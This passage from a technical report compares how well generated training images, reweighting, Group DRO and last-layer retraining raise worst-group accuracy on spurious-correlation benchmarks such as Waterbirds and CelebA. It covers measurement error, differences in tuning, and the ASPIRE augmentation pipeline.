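# How much generated training images raise worst-group accuracy, compared with reweighting, Group DRO and last-layer retraining

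## Worst-group accuracy and the benchmarks that measure it

In image classification, a spurious correlation is a link between an image's class and another attribute, such as the background, that holds in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on the link can do well on images like those it trained on and fail on the exceptions. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the images correctly. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these images had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background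 where it did worst.

Some remedies use the real images differently, by making the rare combinations count for more during training or by refitting part of the network on balanced data. Generative augmentation instead adds images that a generative model has made or edited, such as waterbirds in a forest. It takes more computation, and it is still unclear how much more it improves accuracy than the other methods do. Published differences are often only a few percentage points, so the answer depends on what the standard benchmarks measure and how precisely they measure it.

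### Groups, worst-group accuracy and average accuracy

A group is one combination of class and spurious attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. Most training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, which makes waterbirds on land and landbirds on water the minority groups. The bias ratio is the share of training images that follow the majority pattern, which is 95% in Waterbirds.

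Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. If acc(g) is the fraction of group g's test images that the classifier labels correctly, then

WGA = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups g.

Average accuracy is less straightforward than it sounds. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, define it as a weighted mean of the group accuracies, in which each group's weight is its share of the training set:

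average accuracy = the sum over g of (training images in g ÷ all training images) × acc(g).

Sagawa and colleagues use the same weighting for Waterbirds. They put half of each kind of test bird on land and half on water, so an unweighted average over the test images would reflect a much less skewed mix of birds and backgrounds than the training set has.

The choice of weights can change average accuracy greatly. A classifier that looks only at the background labels every landbird on land and every waterbird on water correctly and gets everything else wrong. Its average accuracy is 95% if groups are weighted by their share of the training set, but 50% as a plain average over the test images, and its WGA is zero. Average accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers weight them the same way. WGA avoids this problem because it involves no weights.

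### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Papers on generated images repeatedly use three benchmarks. The counts below come from the dataset tables in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) and, for MetaShift, in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023).

| Benchmark | Group (rarest in training first) | Training | Test | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 133 |
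| | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 466 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 133 |
| | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 467 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 180 | 182 |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 | 2,874 |
| | man without blond hair | 66,874 | 7,535 | 8,276 |
| | woman without blond hair | 71,629 | 9,767 | 8,535 |
| MetaShift, training contexts | dog with bench | 145 | – | – |
| | cat with sofa | 231 | – | – |
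| | dog with bike | 367 | – | – |
| | cat with bed | 380 | – | – |
| MetaShift, new context | cat with shelf | – | 201 | 34 |
| | dog with shelf | – | 259 | 47 |

**Waterbirds** consists of collages that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasting them onto scenes from a collection of places. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Because they controlled the process, they could balance the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They note that this is unusual. A validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. The balancing also matters for later comparisons, because the validation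 set holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A method that fits anything to the validation images therefore gets extra real examples of the rarest group.

**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The classifier predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Men make up about 6% of the blond people in the training set, while the people without blond hair are split fairly evenly between women and men. Blond men are therefore the one clear minority group. The training set still contains 1,387 of them, compared with 56 waterbirds on land, so methods that reuse real images have many more examples to use.

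Liang and Zou (2022) built **MetaShift** by sorting the photographs of Visual Genome, a large collection with labels for the objects in each picture, into thousands of subsets such as "cat with sink" or "dog next to a bench". Researchers can assemble many different tests from these subsets. Most work on generated images follows a version set out by Wu and colleagues, in which the training cats appear with sofas or beds and the training dogs with benches or bikes. All the test animals appear with shelves, a context that Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, call "completely novel".

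The "worst group" in this protocol is therefore whichever of the two classes the classifier handles worse in a new setting, not a group that was rare in training. The training set has no minority group of the kind found in Waterbirds, since it contains no cats by bikes and no dogs on sofas, so a method that gives more weight to such exceptions has none to work with. Liang and Zou classified their original shelf test, which used only dogs, as domain generalization, where the test contexts are absent from training. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish spurious correlation from "attribute generalization", where an attribute never occurs in training.

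MetaShift is also the name of a second benchmark. Liang and Zou built another cat-and-dog task in which the spurious attribute is indoors or outdoors and all four groups occur in training. The version that Yang and colleagues use has 2,276 training images and 874 test images, with 196 images in the smallest training group. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives the same totals. A MetaShift score from either of these papers does not measure performance on the shelf test. The training sets for the shelf test also differ slightly between papers. Luo and colleagues count 1,024 training images and Wu and colleagues have 1,123, though their test sets match.

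### The methods and the labels they need

Four ways of training on real images serve as baselines for generation. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all training images. *Reweighting* makes the rare groups count for more, through larger loss weights, repeated sampling or the removal of majority images. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) minimizes the worst group's loss by shifting weight during training towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Last-layer retraining* freezes a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Its standard version is deep feature reweighting (DFR).

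These methods differ in how much they need to know about the groups, and papers usually distinguish three levels of access:

- **Group labels on the training images.** Group DRO needs these, and so does reweighting by group.
- **Group labels on the validation images only.** Many methods guess at the groups during training and then use labeled validation images to choose their settings.
- **No group labels anywhere.** The method must both train and choose its settings without knowing which images are exceptions.

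Some methods at the middle level use the validation labels only to pick a learning rate or a stopping point, whereas DFR normally fits its last layer to the labeled validation images. Papers classify DFR differently as a result. Joshi and colleagues group it with the methods that have group labels only for the validation set, while Luo and colleagues list it beside Group DRO and mark its validation labels as used in training.

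Using group labels only to choose settings can account for most of a method's success. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network once, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong. It needs no group labels in training. In the comparison that Luo and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, JTT reaches 81.1% WGA on CelebA when its users choose the settings with group-labeled validation images, and 40.6% when they do not. Joshi and colleagues report that a poor choice from a carefully chosen range of settings can lower WGA by more than 70%. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst *class*, which requires no group labels, may partly solve this problem. Yang and colleagues found that it worked surprisingly well.

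Such tables can miss the group information used to generate images. Someone who asks an image generator for birds on both water and land already knows the spurious attribute, even if no training image has a group label.

### How precisely a test set can measure WGA

A test set is a sample. A classifier that would be right on 90% of all possible photographs of waterbirds on land will score somewhat above or below 90% on any particular 642 of them. If its true accuracy on a group is p and the test set holds n images of that group, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard error of

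√(p(1 − p) / n).

For Waterbirds, with p = 0.90 and n = 642, the standard error is √(0.09 / 642) = 0.0118, or about 1.2 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for all three benchmarks at accuracies typical of good methods. It assumes that the worst group is a waterbird group, blond men and cats, respectively.

| Benchmark | Accuracy assumed | Test images in group | Standard error | 95% interval | Validation images in group | Standard error in validation |
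|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90% | 642 | 1.2 points | ±2.3 | 133 | 2.6 points |
| CelebA | 88% | 180 | 2.4 points | ±4.7 | 182 | 2.4 points |
| MetaShift (shelf) | 80% | 201 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 | 34 | 6.9 points |

CelebA has almost 20,000 test images, but its worst-group accuracy is usually measured on just 180 images of blond men, so each image can change the result by more than half a percentage point. The last column matters for tuning, because a choice between two settings on MetaShift based on their accuracy on 34 cats is largely down to chance.

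The formula also assumes the worst group is known in advance, but WGA is the lowest of several noisy accuracy estimates. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, even if the classifier is equally good on all of them, and warns that it becomes unreliable when the groups are small. The effect is modest with few groups, but a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on both cats and dogs would still have an expected WGA of about 78.5% on the MetaShift shelf test, because one of the two scores will usually come out low. This lowers measured WGA mainly for methods that equalize accuracy across groups.

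Whether errors of this size matter depends on how far apart the methods are. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods and calculated the standard deviation of their WGA on each benchmark. It was 13.9 points on CelebA, 5.3 on Waterbirds and 3.0 on the indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift. The first two benchmarks can separate good methods from bad ones. The third does so only weakly, and Bell and colleagues found that its spurious correlation contributes little to the difficulty of the task. But comparisons between a generative method and a well-tuned baseline are mostly between top-ranked methods, whose WGAs differ by much less than these standard deviations. Bell and colleagues also found that a method that ranks high on one benchmark may not rank high on another. In the results they analyzed, DFR was the best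 method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of objects in varied contexts.

The "±" that most papers print after each score is usually the standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds, not the sampling error just calculated. Luo and colleagues, for example, report 89.5 ± 0.1 for their method on Waterbirds, while the sampling error at that accuracy is 1.2 points, about twelve times as large. All three runs are tested on the same 642 images, so more runs would not show whether those images happen to be easy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which is about language models, distinguishes noise due to the choice of test items from noise due to the model's randomness; averaging over runs reduces only the latter.

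Sagawa and colleagues instead report binomial errors, in parentheses beside their main results. For Group DRO they give 91.4 (1.1) on Waterbirds and 88.9 (2.3) on CelebA, and these errors match the binomial formula with n = 642 and n = 180. Later tables can put such errors in the same column as spreads over repeated runs. For example, Wu and colleagues state that they repeated all experiments three times, but their Waterbirds entry for ERM, 63.7 ± 1.9, is identical to Sagawa and colleagues' score and binomial error.

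Sampling error does not apply in full to a comparison of two methods, because both face the same images. If a photograph is hard, both will tend to get it wrong, and that shared bad luck cancels out of the difference. The right calculation therefore looks only at the images on which they disagree. Suppose method A alone is right on b images and method B alone on c. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

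√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Method A might correctly classify 584 of the 642 waterbirds on land (91.0%) and method B 571 (88.9%), a difference of 2.0 points. If the scores are treated as coming from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so it is not evidence that A is better. The paired standard error depends on how many images the methods disagree on, even when the two accuracies stay the same. If they disagree on 33 images, 23 in favor of A and 10 in favor of B, it is 0.9 points and A's advantage looks real. If they disagree on 71 images, 42 in favor of A and 29 in favor of B, it is 1.3 points and the advantage is doubtful.

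*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends the paired calculation whenever practical. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) paired each vision model's answers on altered images with its answers on the originals. This reduced the standard error of the accuracy change by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for what the paper calls extreme recapture.

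A paired test requires each method's answer for every image, or at least the counts b and c. The results tables of Luo, Wu, Yadav and their colleagues give only accuracies and spreads over runs, so readers have to use the more cautious unpaired error. With that error, and at the accuracies assumed above, two single runs must differ by about 3.3 points on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 7.8 on the MetaShift shelf test before sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

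## What reweighting, Group DRO and last-layer retraining achieve on real images alone

With careful tuning, the best methods that train only on real images reach a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA. Ordinary training usually scores much lower, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from about 64% to 86% depending on who tuned it. A gain over ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that generated images help. Comparing them with the methods below is a stricter test.

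### Group DRO

The 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on an average loss over 4,795 training images. Group DRO therefore targets the worst group's loss instead. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, the objective is

minimize over θ: the maximum of L_g(θ) over all groups g.

Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this maximum as a weighted sum:

minimize over θ: the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

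where the group weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The two versions are equivalent, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Training then updates the weights and the network in turn:

1. Start with a weight for each group, such as 0.25 for each of four groups.
2. Pick a group at random and an image from that group, and compute the network's loss ℓ on it.
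3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose η is 0.1, all four weights are 0.25, and the network has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. That group's weight rises to 0.25 × exp(0.2) = 0.305, or 0.289 after rescaling, and the other three weights fall to 0.237. The weight keeps growing as long as the group's loss stays above that of the others. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual updates add less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

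This objective does not guarantee good accuracy on new images. Most of these experiments use ResNet-50, an image network large enough to memorize the whole training set. Once it has, the loss is close to zero in every group, and Group DRO has little left to improve. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO network classified every training image correctly, but its WGA on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's.

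They found two ways to prevent memorization. One was to strengthen the ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was to stop training after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The table shows the resulting WGA on the test images.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
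|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Strong regularization hurts ERM but helps Group DRO. When a network cannot fit every image, its errors under ERM fall mostly in the small groups, where they barely raise the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network was right on only 35.7% of its worst training group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

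The strongly penalized Group DRO network still generalized worse on small groups. Its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training favors the smaller group even when the two groups' losses are equal. The adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. A wider search over penalties, stopping points and adjustments produced the published scores of 91.4% and 88.9%.

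### Balancing the groups by sampling

A simpler approach is to show the network equal numbers of images from each group. Oversampling repeats images from the rare groups so that every group appears equally often in training. Subsampling discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

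Sagawa and colleagues used oversampling as a baseline and measured a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. These scores are 3.4 and 5.6 points below their Group DRO results, but sampling error alone could produce gaps of about this size.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with more tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times and chose the one with the best WGA on the validation set. Subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, oversampling 87.6% and 84.3%, and Group DRO 87.1% and 86.9%. The differences between these three methods were not statistically significant on either dataset. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the spurious attribute affects a small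 share of the examples. Subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO.

Subsampling discarded 95% of the Waterbirds training set, yet its WGA was no lower than that of methods that kept every image. A shortage of images overall is therefore unlikely to be what limits accuracy on Waterbirds, which is relevant to adding generated ones. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the extra data.

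Subsampling and oversampling both balance the groups, but oversampling tends to lose more accuracy when the model memorizes its training images. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training without regularization leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the images closest to it. Giving those images more weight, as oversampling does, does not move the boundary, but removing some of them can. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, WGA fell by an average of 12.0 points for oversampling and 10.3 for Group DRO across four datasets, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for a type of linear classifier, that cutting all groups to the same size lowers worst-group error when the data have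 heavy tails.

Balancing the classes instead of the groups requires no group labels, but it is less reliable. Oversampling the rarer class gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA. Subsampling the larger class gave 82.4% on Waterbirds, 3.1 points below tuned ERM, and 79.9% on CelebA. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, discarding some of the exceptions most useful for training.

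### Refitting the last layer

Group DRO and balanced sampling usually train the whole network, but much of it may not need correcting. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on a version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% when the birds were shown on a plain gray background. A second network, trained without any minority images, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the gray backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

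DFR corrects only this final layer:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without using group labels.
2. Remove the final layer and run images through the rest of the network. For ResNet-50, this turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Build a balanced set from the validation images by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. This gives 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.
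4. Fit a new final layer to the balanced set by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

If z_i is the feature vector of image i and y_i its class, the fit in step 4 chooses weights w and an offset b that minimize

Σ_i loss(y_i, w·z_i + b) + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

The second sum is the ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. There are more features than images, so a fit without the penalty could rely on chance patterns. Removing the penalty lowered WGA from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other, then refitted on the whole set. Averaging several fits helped most on CelebA, where a single fit scored 85% and an average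 of three scored 88.6%.

The full DFR procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It also worked on poorly tuned networks, raising one network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 24.1% to 88.0%.

These scores depend partly on the extra real examples in the validation set, which Group DRO uses only to choose settings. Those images are valuable even without the training sets. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, fine-tuned it on the balanced validation images alone, and reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. A generative method that trains only on the training set is therefore at a disadvantage against standard DFR.

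For a fairer comparison with Group DRO, Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on balanced *training* images, using the same data and group labels. WGA was 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. They attribute the lower CelebA result to reusing images the network had already trained on, whose features differ from those of new images. To avoid this, they left the minority groups out of the ERM stage and used them only to refit the last layer. WGA was then 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, similar to Group DRO's published 91.4% and 88.9%. Keeping blond men out of the ERM stage therefore raised WGA on CelebA by 8.3 points.

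However, networks sometimes lose useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) refit the classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*).

### Upweighting and downsampling in the last layer

Instead of discarding images from the larger groups, a refit can give more weight to the smaller ones. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025), in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, compare the two approaches mathematically by treating the features of each group as a Gaussian distribution. This makes it possible to calculate WGA directly. If group g has mean features μ_g and covariance Σ_g, a linear classifier with weights w and offset b has the accuracy

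acc(g) = Φ( y_g (w·μ_g + b) / √(wᵀΣ_g w) ),

where y_g is +1 or −1 depending on the group's class, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With unlimited data, upweighting and downsampling lead to the same classifier, whatever the distribution of the features. A group g that makes up a share π_g of the data and has expected loss L_g contributes π_g L_g to the average loss. Weighting its images by 1/π_g makes this contribution L_g, so training minimizes the sum of L_g over all groups. Downsampling makes all groups equally common, which gives the same sum up to a constant factor. Any difference between the two methods in practice must come from limited data, regularization or the training procedure.

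Both approaches also depend on correct group labels, and Welfert and colleagues extend their comparison to noisy labels. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong at random, about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labelled "land", and about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land would keep that label. Half of the supposed minority group would then be majority images, and balancing would give them the same extra weight as the true minority images.

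### Methods that need fewer group labels

Several methods are designed to find minority images without group labels on the training images. JTT trains one network for a small number of epochs, then trains a second on a set that repeats the images the first misclassified. The assumption is that a briefly trained network relies on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes are mostly minority images. Both the number of epochs and the number of repetitions need tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried between 40 and 60 epochs for the first stage on Waterbirds, between 1 and 10 on CelebA, and between 4 and 100 repetitions. JTT's published WGA on Waterbirds is 86.7%.

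Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) applies a similar idea to the last layer. As Kirichenko and colleagues describe it, AFR trains a network on a random part of the training set and refits the last layer on the rest, with weights that depend on the network's loss on each image, so it does not need a group-balanced set. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) instead refits the last layer on held-out images that the network gets wrong or on which two versions of the network disagree.

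Looking for exceptions through early mistakes, as JTT does, works less well if the network learns the spurious attribute slowly. Joshi and colleagues tested this with SpuCoSun, a dataset of scenes in which computer-generated objects are the spurious attribute. In one version, each type of scene usually contains one kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the other, the object varies among three kinds, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls, so the network takes longer to learn the link. JTT's WGA was 63.5% in the first version and 55.8% in the second, while the WGA of oversampling with known group labels rose from 64.4% to 69.9%.

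Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) requires group labels only for the validation set and uses them to predict groups in the training set. Its published WGA is 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. DFR, with the same labels, scores 3.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 1.5 points lower on CelebA.

Group DRO can also help when group labels are only approximate. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which created 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with exact labels and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty.

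### Scores when one team tunes every method

Most published scores come from researchers promoting one of the methods they compared. Benchmarks by other teams, who tune every method in the same way, provide a check on these scores. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models for the SpuCo benchmark. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, chose the three with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and repeated each with three random seeds. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench. They searched 16 combinations and repeated the best one three times.

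The table gives WGA on Waterbirds first and CelebA second. In the "Published" column, the ERM, oversampling and Group DRO scores come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the DFR scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Published | Idrissi and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 / 47.8 | 85.5 / 79.7 | 80.1 / 78.7 | 69.1 / 62.6 |
| JTT | 86.7 / 81.1 | 85.6 / 75.6 | 83.1 / 81.5 | 72.0 / 70.0 |
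| Oversampling by group | 88.0 / 83.3 | 87.6 / 84.3 | 88.1 / 88.6 | 77.7 / 87.4 |
| Loss weights by group | – | – | – | 86.9 / 89.7 |
| Subsampling by group | – | 89.1 / 85.6 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 88.9 | 87.1 / 86.9 | 85.7 / 89.4 | 78.6 / 89.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 88.3 | – | 90.6 / 89.1 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

Yang and colleagues' scores in this table are optimistic because they come from an experiment that selected models by their WGA on the test set. The scores are meant to show the best each method can do.

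DFR is the most consistent method. Its three Waterbirds scores are within 2.3 points of each other and its CelebA scores within 2.1, differences that sampling error could explain. Group DRO is similarly consistent on CelebA, but its rerun scores on Waterbirds are 4 to 13 points below the published one. One possible reason is the adjustment for group size, which added 5.9 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment and which Idrissi and colleagues don't list among the settings they tuned. A Group DRO score of 79% on Waterbirds is therefore a much easier baseline for generated images to beat than a score of 91%.

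ERM varies the most, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Its highest scores come from searches that chose the learning rate, batch size and stopping point by WGA on validation images with group labels. These ERM baselines therefore depend on group labels, even though training didn't use them.

Neither SpuCo nor SubpopBench supports a general preference for Group DRO over simple balancing. In SpuCo, oversampling by group beat Group DRO on four of five datasets, including Waterbirds, and scored 0.8 points lower on CelebA. The choice of balancing method can matter more than the choice between balancing and Group DRO. In SubpopBench, weighting the loss by group scored 9.2 points higher on Waterbirds than oversampling, though both aim at the same balance.

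In SpuCo, Spare scored highest on Waterbirds (91.6%) and progressive data expansion (PDE) scored highest on CelebA (91.0%). Spare clusters the training images of each class by the network's early outputs and samples the clusters equally. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the other images. Members of Joshi's team helped develop both methods, so these results are less independent than those for DFR and Group DRO. Spare and PDE also beat the next-best methods by only 1.0 and 1.6 points.

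### How tuning and model selection change the results

Tuning alone can change published results considerably. An earlier study had found consistently low worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset with more than one spurious attribute. Joshi and colleagues retuned the methods and improved their scores by 23% on average and by up to 37%. A new method could easily appear better by that much if its developers tuned it thoroughly but copied the baseline's settings from another paper.

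Careful tuning is harder without group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, WGA fell, on average across four datasets, by 14.9 points for Group DRO, 17.2 for oversampling and 10.4 for subsampling. Yang and colleagues measured how much of this loss the worst-class criterion avoids. They compared several rules for when to stop training against the best possible choice. On CelebA, WGA was 18.6 points below that best when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy, and 5.0 points below when it stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy. The average gaps over six datasets were 15.0 and 1.8 points.

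A good selection rule does not fully replace group labels. When SubpopBench removes them from both the training and validation sets, Group DRO, reweighting and DFR can balance only the classes. On CelebA, WGA fell from 89.0% to 68.3% for Group DRO, from 89.7% to 69.6% for loss reweighting and from 90.4% to 73.7% for DFR. On Waterbirds, DFR fell only from 91.0% to 89.0%, likely because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. If DFR refits the last layer on these images, balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the 89.0% would then depend on group information already built into the dataset.

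A high WGA can also come with lower precision. In SubpopBench's CelebA results with known groups, 76.4% of the people whom the ERM network labeled blond were blond, compared with 61.5% for Group DRO and 63.2% for DFR. Group DRO and DFR find more of the blond men partly by applying the label "blond" more readily. A comparison with generated images should therefore include precision, because a method with the same WGA and fewer false positives would be an improvement.

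The benefit of balancing also depends on the type of dataset. Yang and colleagues measured the effects of balancing the final classifier and the rest of the network separately. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the classifier raised WGA by an average of 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing the rest of the network lowered it by 0.3. On datasets whose test images have attributes that never occur in training, balancing either part lowered WGA by 0.4 points. The MetaShift shelf test belongs to this second type, so reweighting and last-layer retraining are likely to help less there than on Waterbirds or CelebA. Even on the indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift, where all groups occur in training, Group DRO scored only 83.1% and DFR 81.4% when group labels were unavailable, compared with 82.1% for ERM.

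## Adding the same generated images to nine training methods: ASPIRE

Group DRO, balanced sampling and last-layer retraining already recover most of the accuracy that ordinary training loses on minority images, so a useful test of generated images is whether they also help these methods. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) ran this test by adding generated images to the training data of nine methods, including ERM, Group DRO, group subsampling and DFR. Worst-group accuracy rose for every method on all four datasets. The gains were largest for some of the weakest methods and were only between 1 and 2 points for Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA.

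### How the images are made

ASPIRE needs no prior description of the spurious attribute. It removes things from training images and records which removals make an ERM network fail:

1. Train a network with ERM and draw a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly. Most of them will be majority images.
2. Caption each sampled image with an automatic captioning model.
3. Ask a language model to list the foreground objects and the background in the caption, leaving out the class itself, and to suggest a contrasting background. For a dog sled pictured with a man and two dogs in the snow, the list is the man, the dogs and the snow, and the suggested background is a desert.
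4. Erase one object at a time and fill in the gap, or replace the background. Keep an edited image only if the ERM network now misclassifies it.
5. For each class, count which removals caused the most errors, merging similar phrases such as "dog" and "two dogs", and select the top three.
6. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on the edited images for those three items. Then generate new images of the class and add them to the training data.

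The fine-tuning in step 6 uses textual inversion, which adjusts only the generator's internal representation of one word, here the class name. Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary prompts were not enough, because Stable Diffusion often included a dog when prompted for a dog sled without one.

On Waterbirds, the pipeline identified lakes, beaches and river banks as the shortcuts for waterbirds, and forests, woods and branches for landbirds. This matches how the dataset was built. On CelebA, the edits swap the person's gender instead, because erasing the person would leave no hair to classify.

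The filter in step 4 keeps edited images that the network misclassifies, but the network may misclassify an image because the edit damaged the object rather than because it removed the shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues show examples in which the background editor also altered the foreground object. They report that the fine-tuned generator still sometimes drew dogs with its dog sleds.

An ablation that removed one part of the pipeline at a time suggests which steps matter. The full pipeline had a mean WGA of 71.8%, which matches the average over all nine methods and four datasets. Without any added images, that average is 66.5%. Skipping the object removals lowered the mean only to 70.7%, but skipping the background replacements lowered it to 66.4%, which erases the whole gain. (The accompanying text instead states that the object removals matter more.) Training on the edited images without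 the generator gave 65.8%, so the benefit depends on the newly generated images and not on the edits alone.

### Gains for each method

Two of the four datasets have not appeared earlier in this report. The task in SpuCo Dogs is to classify dogs as big or small. Small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors, and the training set has 17,000 majority and 1,000 minority images. Hard ImageNet contains classes that usually appear alongside the same objects or people, such as volleyballs with players. None of its 19,097 training images are minority images, so Ghosh and colleagues collected a test set of 375 images with the usual objects or people and 375 without them.

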